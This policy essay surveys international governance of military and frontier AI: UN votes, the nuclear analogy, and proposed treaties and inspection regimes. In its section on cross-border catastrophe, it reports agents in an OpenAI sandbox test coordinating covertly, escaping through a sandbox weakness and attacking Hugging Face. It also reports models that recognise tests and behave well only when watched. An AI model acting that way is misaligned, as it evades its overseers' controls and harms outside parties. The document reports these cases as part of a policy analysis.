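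The United States had supported the 2024 resolution under President Biden, but the Trump administration opposed the new text. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the administration's explanation that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The administration was objecting to where the talks might lead, rather than to the three-day meeting itself. Guterres had in fact called for a dedicated process on military AI six months earlier.

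The UN General Assembly adopted Mexico's separate resolution on nuclear weapons, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. These are the sensors, computers and links through which a government learns of an attack, decides on a response and passes on its orders. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

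No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) collects their reasons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in these systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan objected that the text was too narrow and did not account for differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose.

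Some of these governments have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom have a stated policy of human control over all actions critical to a nuclear decision, which the resolution cites. India told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

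But the resolution covers much more than the final decision. A president may keep sole authority to launch and still rely on a false alarm from an AI early-warning system. Mennesson and Harjani point out that developers have little data for training or testing such a system, and that people under pressure tend to trust its advice too much. They also describe these networks as isolated and opaque by design, which makes outside checks very hard. The resolution doesn't ask for such checks and only invites governments to report voluntarily on their policies, "without prejudice to national security".

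### What followed in 2026

Even outside the UN, support for common rules was limited. The third Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit, part of a series the Netherlands started in 2023, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of 80 states signed the summit's recommendations that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail.

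The Geneva talks took place from 15 to 17 June without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes sessions on systems already in use, including Maven, which had helped US forces to identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants discussed options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. Russia rejected any binding measure, and participants broadly agreed only that further talks would be useful. GCSP (2026), a security policy centre in Geneva, sees the beginnings of a permanent forum in these talks in its paper *AI in the Military Domain*, but expects the reluctance of the great powers to make one difficult.

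The great powers were more willing to pay for research. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer, and its director, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers had contributed, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. The centre was due to launch a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers in October. Funding the centre commits the United States and Russia to very little, since the guidelines UNIDIR is writing for industry are voluntary.

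When the First Committee met that month, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The majority on autonomous weapons hardly changed. That autumn's resolution had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, compared with 164 votes the year before.

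Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision. On 21 November its 128 members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

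### Three different problems

These debates tend to conflate AI in nuclear command systems, AI in weapons generally, and advanced AI as a danger in itself. The three differ in who could cause the harm and what would prevent it.

Only the nine nuclear-armed governments can create the risk that AI in nuclear command leads to a launch by accident or on bad information. The usual remedy is to keep people in charge of the systems. An agreement among the nine would cover the whole problem if they could trust each other to keep it.

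Many more countries can put AI into weapons. UN disarmament talks on military AI are mainly about its use, such as how much human judgement an attack requires and which weapons no army could use lawfully. After more than ten years, negotiators still have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether a weapon must identify possible targets by itself to count as autonomous, or only select and attack them. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include identification, partly because a definition without it might cover ordinary guided missiles.

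Advanced AI could be dangerous even without military use if its developer cannot reliably control it. The UN Panel published a brief on this risk in September 2026. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, describes the Panel as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. A government could keep humans in charge of every nuclear decision while a company in the same country trained a model that nobody could control. A limit on very large training runs might prevent that, but it would hardly affect a drone that recognises tanks, because the drone's software needs little compute.

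Politicians sometimes discuss military AI and the control of advanced AI together. In his September speech to the Assembly, Guterres called for both a ban on "killer robots" and "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump, who spoke less than an hour later, rejected any international scheme to control AI and announced that its official name was now "superintelligence". Because the new name applies to all AI, an American objection to discussing military superintelligence covers the simplest targeting software as well as machines that could become more intelligent than the people who made them.

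### One model, two mandates

The division between civilian and military AI works well enough for a missile guidance system or a homework tutor, but badly for a general-purpose model that can find unknown software flaws, such as the one that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

The UN Panel may study such a model while a company is training it. The First Committee has no obvious mandate to consider it then, since no army is using it yet. If military hackers later use the finished model to prepare an attack on an enemy's power grid, the subject passes to diplomats who have no scientific panel of their own.

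Countries do not agree on what counts as military. Persi Paoli and colleagues found that some give their armed forces tasks such as policing, disaster relief and the protection of critical infrastructure, while others limit them to the battlefield. Soldiers in one country might therefore use an AI model to look for flaws in the power grid, while a civilian agency does the same work in another.

Biological weapons are a concern in the UN's disarmament work. In the UN report of June 2025, Guterres warned that AI can make it easier for both states and private groups to develop chemical and biological weapons. Treaties already ban biological weapons however they are made, but the main one, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectorate. The UN Panel is allowed to study how much a model helps terrorists but not how much it helps a state's weapons programme, although measuring either would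 require many of the same tests. Guterres urged governments to evaluate AI's effect on these treaties but did not assign the testing to any UN body.

The largest gap is in the period before a model is used, when a developer decides whether to train it, how to guard the weights, and whether to sell access or publish them. IAEA inspectors work at the equivalent stage for nuclear material. The Panel can describe the developer's choices but cannot tell governments what to do about them. The First Committee could make recommendations, but its resolutions deal with AI in the military domain.

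The Security Council could deal with both military and civilian AI, since it may take up any threat to peace. In a November 2026 debate there, Guterres spoke about military AI, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" in the same speech, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. But the United States or Russia could veto any binding decision.

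The Assembly's work on economic development is reinforcing the division. In late November its Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution calling for wider access to AI for developing countries. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. The text explicitly excludes military applications, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

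## The argument that AI should be controlled like nuclear technology

No UN body can inspect frontier AI while a company is developing it. People who think the UN should have this power often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tends to mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when asked how the world might regulate AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could end up in weapons. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both study nuclear policy, discuss these comparisons in a critical September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika published in Russian as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*.

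Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Their subjects range from deterrence to liability law, but the case for an AI inspectorate comes down to one argument:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders.
2. Competition keeps any one state or company from holding back alone.
3. Building advanced AI takes a scarce input that outsiders can detect.
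4. Rival states have verified each other's restraint before, despite deep distrust.
5. States should therefore build a comparable regime for AI.

The conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption that no cheaper remedy would work.

Whether AI needs a scarce and detectable input depends on how closely chips resemble uranium in this respect, and on how fast a finished model spreads. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest training runs are too big and expensive to hide. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) deny in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has any equivalent of enriched uranium. The evidence on whether restraint can be verified comes from the record of the IAEA and the arms control treaties, and from what inspectors could do in a data centre. Baker, whose research Hatz covers, thinks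 AI agreements might be no harder to verify than nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Panda and James McKeon warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expect the same for AI.

### Could AI cause a catastrophe across borders?

Harm from software crosses borders easily, so the doubtful part of this premise is whether AI could cause a catastrophe. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, describes recent evidence from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access, on a task that its designers thought impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. They then used a weakness in the sandbox to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company,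 to get the information they needed.

The incident shows that agents can work together to break out of a test and attack an outside company without being told to. It is weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Panda and LaRoche write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models leaving their test environments, but that none of these escapes has yet caused large-scale harm.

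Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. By "speculative" they mean that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. The risk of a nuclear war in the next ten years is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made.

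They doubt the catastrophe because organisations give AI systems responsibility in stages. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. They argue that a system that misreads instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail the early, harmless trials.

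That is a good argument about clumsy systems, but a system that behaves well only during tests would pass the trials, and the UN Panel reports that some models can already recognise a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They expect AI to help detect it, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. The OpenAI test is also a problem for the idea of trust in stages. It was an early trial, before any customer had given the agents any responsibility, and it still harmed another company.

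Misuse is a less disputed way that AI could cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will use AI for cyberattacks and that it may lower some barriers to biological weapons, although an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

The premise therefore holds as supporters usually state it, which is only that AI *could* cause a catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor note that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude because there is no record of similar events, and they reject cost-benefit analysis based on such numbers. Their objection is strongest against expensive and restrictive measures. It hardly applies to inspections meant to find out how dangerous the models are, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to collect more evidence on AI use and failures.

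### Does competition prevent restraint?

Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose two states choose between holding back and racing, and these numbers show how well one of them does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
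| Race | 5 | 1 |

Racing gives the higher number whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

Playing the game repeatedly can change this. If one state cheats on an agreement to hold back, it gets 5 a round until the rival notices, and then both race for good and get 1 a round. Let each round count for $\delta$ times as much as the round before, and let the rival take $k$ rounds to notice. Holding back is then the better choice as long as

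$$\delta^k \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, an agreement survives if the rival notices cheating within six rounds and fails if the rival takes seven. This is the theoretical case for inspections, which can shorten the time a cheat has to get ahead even though they cannot make rivals trust each other.

Kluth thinks AI is changing too fast for this kind of stability and that a better model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. A crash is the worst result for both, so a driver who is sure the other won't swerve does better to swerve. If the AI race is like this, holding back alone is humiliating but not irrational.

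Neither game fits well if a single reckless developer could bring disaster on everyone. A country could be harmed by its rival's AI system even if it held back, and by its own if it won the race. A government that fully believed in this danger would gain nothing from building such a system first. Governments that race must therefore doubt the danger, or think that they could control their own system and the rival could not. President Trump, whom Kluth quotes as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", sees the United States as slightly ahead and does not want to slow down. Much of the pressure to compete thus comes from disagreement about whether AI could be catastrophic at all.

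How much a state loses by coming second also matters. Horowitz and Kahn argue that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If they are right, a country that slowed down for a year would lose some advantage but could still catch up. They accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting lead, but consider this unproven. A government that expects such a lead has little reason to care about later rounds of the game, and no inspection regime is likely to satisfy it.

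Companies do sometimes limit the release of their models unilaterally. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted users so that they could repair security flaws, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. But both companies had already built these models. Amodei has since called for the government to stop the deployment of risky models, which suggests that he does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

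A government can deal with competition among its own companies without a treaty, by passing a law that binds all of them. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider this domestic work both harder and more urgent than international frameworks. The premise about competition supports an international regime only to the extent that fear of foreign rivals would stop governments from passing such laws. For frontier AI, the governments concerned are mainly those of the United States and China.

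### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Horowitz and Kahn think nuclear controls are a poor model for AI for one reason alone: AI has uses in almost every industry, while nuclear weapons have very few. They observe that having more people with physics doctorates also makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates doctorates as they do weapons.

Their point would rule out a plan to inspect all AI, but Belfield's plan covers only the most advanced data-centre chips, which Belfield and colleagues estimated at less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Regulators would still have to decide where to set the threshold. The NPT could use the nuclear explosion as a clear dividing line, but AI improves by degrees, so any threshold is partly arbitrary, and one set too low would hold back a great deal of harmless work.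 Because AI is so broad, a regime to control it would have to be narrow and easy to revise.

A second common objection is that AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Panda and LaRoche doubt that escapes from test environments can sustain public support for an oversight regime, because such incidents are remote from most people's lives. Belfield answered this objection in 2024, arguing that the leading governments largely agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. But a government can agree about the threat and still refuse international control, as Trump did at the UN in September 2026. Tests are also weaker evidence if the models can recognise that they are being tested.

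The critics may, however, overrate what a demonstration achieves. Baruch's plan failed even though he presented it only ten months after Hiroshima, and the NPT came 23 years after the bomb. AI today more closely resembles the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test in 1945, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. According to Grace, whose study Hatz summarises, Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

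Without a demonstrated catastrophe, a full inspectorate is unlikely for now, though the argument for control may still be right. Governments could instead agree in advance on what they would do if tests revealed a particular danger. Belfield notes that a group of governments promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to work out thresholds for severe risk.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in ownership: states built the first nuclear weapons and still guard them, while private companies build frontier AI and profit by distributing it. War on the Rocks contrasts the elaborate American effort to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control with an AI business that depends on rapid and widespread use. It adds that a president who can order a nuclear strike is at least an elected official whom Congress can impeach, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors.

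An international regime could reach private AI companies through their governments. The NPT places its obligations on states, yet IAEA inspectors visit power plants that private companies own. Governments can command AI companies too, as the United States did when it made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026. A bigger difficulty is that companies can lobby against a treaty. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies opposed an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar fears about inspectors in their data centres, so inspections would have to reveal very little about the work they check.

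Nobody can separate the peaceful uses of an AI model from the harmful ones, and this difference from nuclear technology is the hardest to design around. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a weapon designer would want about 90 per cent. Inspectors can measure the difference, which makes the NPT's bargain workable. An AI model has no equivalent of the enrichment level. The same weights can help a company find and repair a software flaw or help a criminal find and exploit it. The model's owner can filter requests and choose customers, but neither precaution works once the weights are public.

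This rules out copying the NPT's bargain directly, because a state that received a frontier model for peaceful purposes would also receive its other abilities. Hickey, another of the researchers Hatz covers, concludes from the INF Treaty that inspectors must be able to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones for an agreement to work, and wants researchers to work on making this possible. But the objection is much weaker against a limit on training. If the danger is that nobody can control a system, its owner's peaceful intentions are irrelevant, and an inspector would not need to know what the system was for.

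Hatz thinks critics give these differences too much weight. Nuclear history also provides concepts such as deterrence, makes radical proposals easier to discuss, and shows which mistakes to avoid. One lesson of the Baruch Plan, for example, is that rivals will reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does not support the argument for an inspectorate, because a historian can learn from a failed plan without concluding that anyone should copy it.

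### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the unstated assumption that less drastic measures wouldn't work. They want governments to invest in resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, and to stop trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at installing fixes. For years, free tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders made good use of these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.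 Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

Some critics expect non-proliferation to impose much greater burdens and achieve less for AI than for nuclear weapons. Even with uranium as a bottleneck, controlling nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. In AI, they write, hostile states can match the best models within months, and open-weight models are also only months behind. A government determined to stop the spread would have to license models, ban the publication of weights and perhaps restrict where researchers could work. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these controls could all fail at once, leaving a society that had relied on them badly prepared. Non-proliferation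 would also concentrate AI in a few hands, which these critics fear more than an AI escaping control.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access might help for a while, but a delay of a few months may be worth more than they imply. Mozilla's surge of AI-assisted security fixes in April 2026 suggests that even a short head start over attackers could make a large difference. A temporary restriction can give defenders time to become resilient, so restricting access and building resilience are less opposed than the debate suggests.

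Resilience also requires some international agreement. If one country screens orders for dangerous genetic material and its neighbour does not, an attacker can order from the neighbour. Governments would need common standards and a way to check whether others applied them, although checking a few suppliers would be far easier than policing AI development.

A more serious reply is that resilience depends on society surviving the first failure and learning from it. Software companies could learn from worms because the damage, though large, was limited and repairable, but an irreversible loss of control over AI would not allow this. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the problem. They recommend many measures that would help in any future, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour open model releases, while admitting that these could make a superintelligent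 AI harder to control. They would proceed with caution and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government could relax restrictions on models later but could not reverse a decision to allow their release.

The case for relying on resilience alone therefore depends on how likely a loss of control is, a question Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their general view of AI but accepts that their policies may be right, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. However, it also argues that the United States and its allies should keep control of the direction of AI, which sounds more like a reason to win the race than to release models to everyone.

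Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience. Building it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can give orders to a few AI companies almost overnight. This weakens the claim that resilience is the easier policy, though it doesn't show that restrictions work better.

### Chemical weapons and civil aviation

Chemical weapons controls have to cover private companies and substances with both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients according to their purpose. A company may hold them for permitted uses, in types and amounts that fit those uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit commercial plants to check that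 they comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model than the NPT for writing rules about a technology that is useful everywhere, but not obviously a better one for checking compliance. Chemical inspectors can take samples, and they can infer something about an owner's plans from the amount of an ingredient in a warehouse. They could not infer this from a copy of a model's weights. Inspections have limits even for chemicals. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

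Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its auditors check whether governments supervise their airlines properly, and other governments can keep out aircraft from countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues have proposed a similar organisation for AI, which would certify whole jurisdictions. Belfield compares this with an IAEA for AI, which would monitor individual companies and data centres. Belfield sees a spectrum between the two, but notes that the ICAO is not backed by a non-proliferation treaty.

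Certification would suit an industry of private companies, and governments would probably accept it more readily than foreign inspectors. Aviation standards improved because investigators could study each crash and airlines could apply the lessons before the next one. Many AI failures will be limited enough to learn from in the same way. But auditors who examine a country's laws and regulators would be unlikely to find a training run that its government had decided to hide.

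## Proposed treaties and international agencies for AI

The first plans for an international nuclear agency went far beyond auditing or inspection. In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. If every country could run its own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each owner meant to do with the uranium. To avoid that problem, the advisers proposed that only an international authority be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it or separate plutonium. A government caught running such a plant would then be in breach, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would not get far ahead of its rivals.

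Baruch adopted most of this scheme. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto over punishments and to letting foreigners survey its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. It also expected most members of the authority to side with Washington. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and discuss controls afterwards. Meanwhile, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and Congress passed a law against sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. In December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

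A better plan might have failed too, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. But the dispute over which step comes first could easily recur with AI. The leading country would want inspections to start before it gave up its advantage, while its rival would want to delay them until it had done so.

### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would cover projects above some threshold of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. Three weeks later Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added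 that only the UN's member states could create one.

OpenAI's leaders called for an agency that could restrict the deployment of AI models. The IAEA has never had a comparable power over nuclear companies. It inspects, reports, and helps countries use nuclear technology, but national regulators decide whether a company may open a reactor.

People now use "IAEA for AI" for at least four kinds of body. A standard-setter writes tests and rules and leaves governments to enforce them. An inspectorate, like the IAEA, checks whether states or companies keep their promises. A licensing authority decides whether a training run or release may go ahead. A joint developer builds the most advanced systems itself, as Baruch's authority would have run the enrichment plants. Many proposals combine two or more of these.

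In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, companies would give the body their frontier models for testing 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body could also slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis hopes other countries will build on the American tests, but ITPro doubts that foreign companies would submit to them except to gain access to the US market. Shortly before Hassabis made his proposal, China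 had called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards for national AI regulators and certify each country whose regulator met them. The organisation would audit the national officials who inspect AI companies, but would not inspect companies or license models itself. Each country would decide what to do about models already in use. The arrangement would have no end date, but a country could lose its certificate.

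Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones by refusing to import their goods made with AI, and might also refuse to export chips to them. Trager and colleagues borrowed this approach partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Banks are wary of dealing with countries on its blacklist, so governments try hard to stay off it.

The import ban looks harder to apply now than it did in 2023. Customs officers can't tell from a car or a medicine whether its maker used AI to design it, and companies use AI in so much of their work that a strict ban would come close to a general embargo. A ban on exporting chips would be easier to enforce. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

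### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield's scheme relies on chips from the start. It begins with national laws that would first require companies to notify their government before a frontier training run. Later, regulators might have to approve each run before it began, and then each release. An International AI Agency would then harmonize and monitor the national systems. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and help countries share in the benefits.

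A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT, would penalize countries that stayed outside. Only countries certified by the agency could import the most advanced AI chips. The suppliers would give each of these chips an identity number, enter it in a registry, track who held it, carry out random audits, and eventually build controls into the chip itself. Belfield thinks the suppliers would have more leverage than nuclear exporters do. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

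Belfield also proposes a joint developer, a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together. It would start as a pilot, grow, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. This order would probably deter China. The NPT offered civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, which most of them did not have. China, by contrast, would have to open its AI industry to inspection in return for chips while a group led by its main rival trained the world's most capable models, a position similar to the one the Soviet Union turned down in 1946.

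The scheme has no end date and can do little to control existing models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without a chip exporter's permission. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build and admits that they rest on the assumption that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that, the case for these institutions would be much weaker.

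### Halting progress towards superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has argued for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its researchers want to prevent anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years.

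Members would ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, set slightly below what the leading models of mid-2025 had needed. A medium-sized run could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre had approved it in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Small runs would need no permission. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster of more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored sites.

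The agreement treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector who finds a forbidden training run does not have to prove what it was for. The American advisers of 1946 had the same idea about forbidden nuclear plants. The disadvantage is that a general ban on large runs also covers harmless ones, though the coalition could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

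MIRI has also drafted a treaty with nearly the same limits but very different decision-making. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

| | Agreement led by the US and China | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | The US and China, who may add others | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states |
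| Most decisions | Consensus | Majority |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Consensus | Majority |
| Medium-sized training runs | Need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | May start if the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days |
| Information about declared runs | The agency shares it with the US and China | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation |
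| Budget | Council members pay | All members pay, on a scale based on the UN's |

The consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues would partly compensate for the veto with permanent monitoring of declared sites and with each country's own intelligence services. The draft treaty has no such veto, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on an inspection of their own territory.

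Taiwan is another difficulty, since TSMC is based there and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspectors through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### A ban on research

Limits on training would not be enough for MIRI's purpose, because as methods improved, a legal training run could eventually produce a dangerous model, perhaps on ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. An international body would decide which research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or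 medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. But Congress passed that law when the government still held much of the important knowledge, whereas the basic methods of AI are already in textbooks and university courses around the world. Scher and colleagues accept that this makes a ban difficult and that restricting research is "normally a bad idea."

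Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because few people do the most advanced work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. But many more people could do some of the forbidden research. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. They concede that a few people with common hardware might develop a new kind of AI without anyone noticing.

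### Existing models and the end of the halt

MIRI's proposed agreement would let people keep using existing AI models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above its training limit, and nobody could withdraw the ones already published. The agreement would limit only the amount of further training for existing models.

This part of the plan is badly out of date. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, these did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once models could automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran them as well as how they trained them, with more intrusive checks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build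 its successors. If Amodei is right, halting training today would still leave data centres running models that could do the banned research.

MIRI's agreement has no fixed end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong protections against misuse. Changes would need consensus in the council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place even if the other thought it was safe to relax them.

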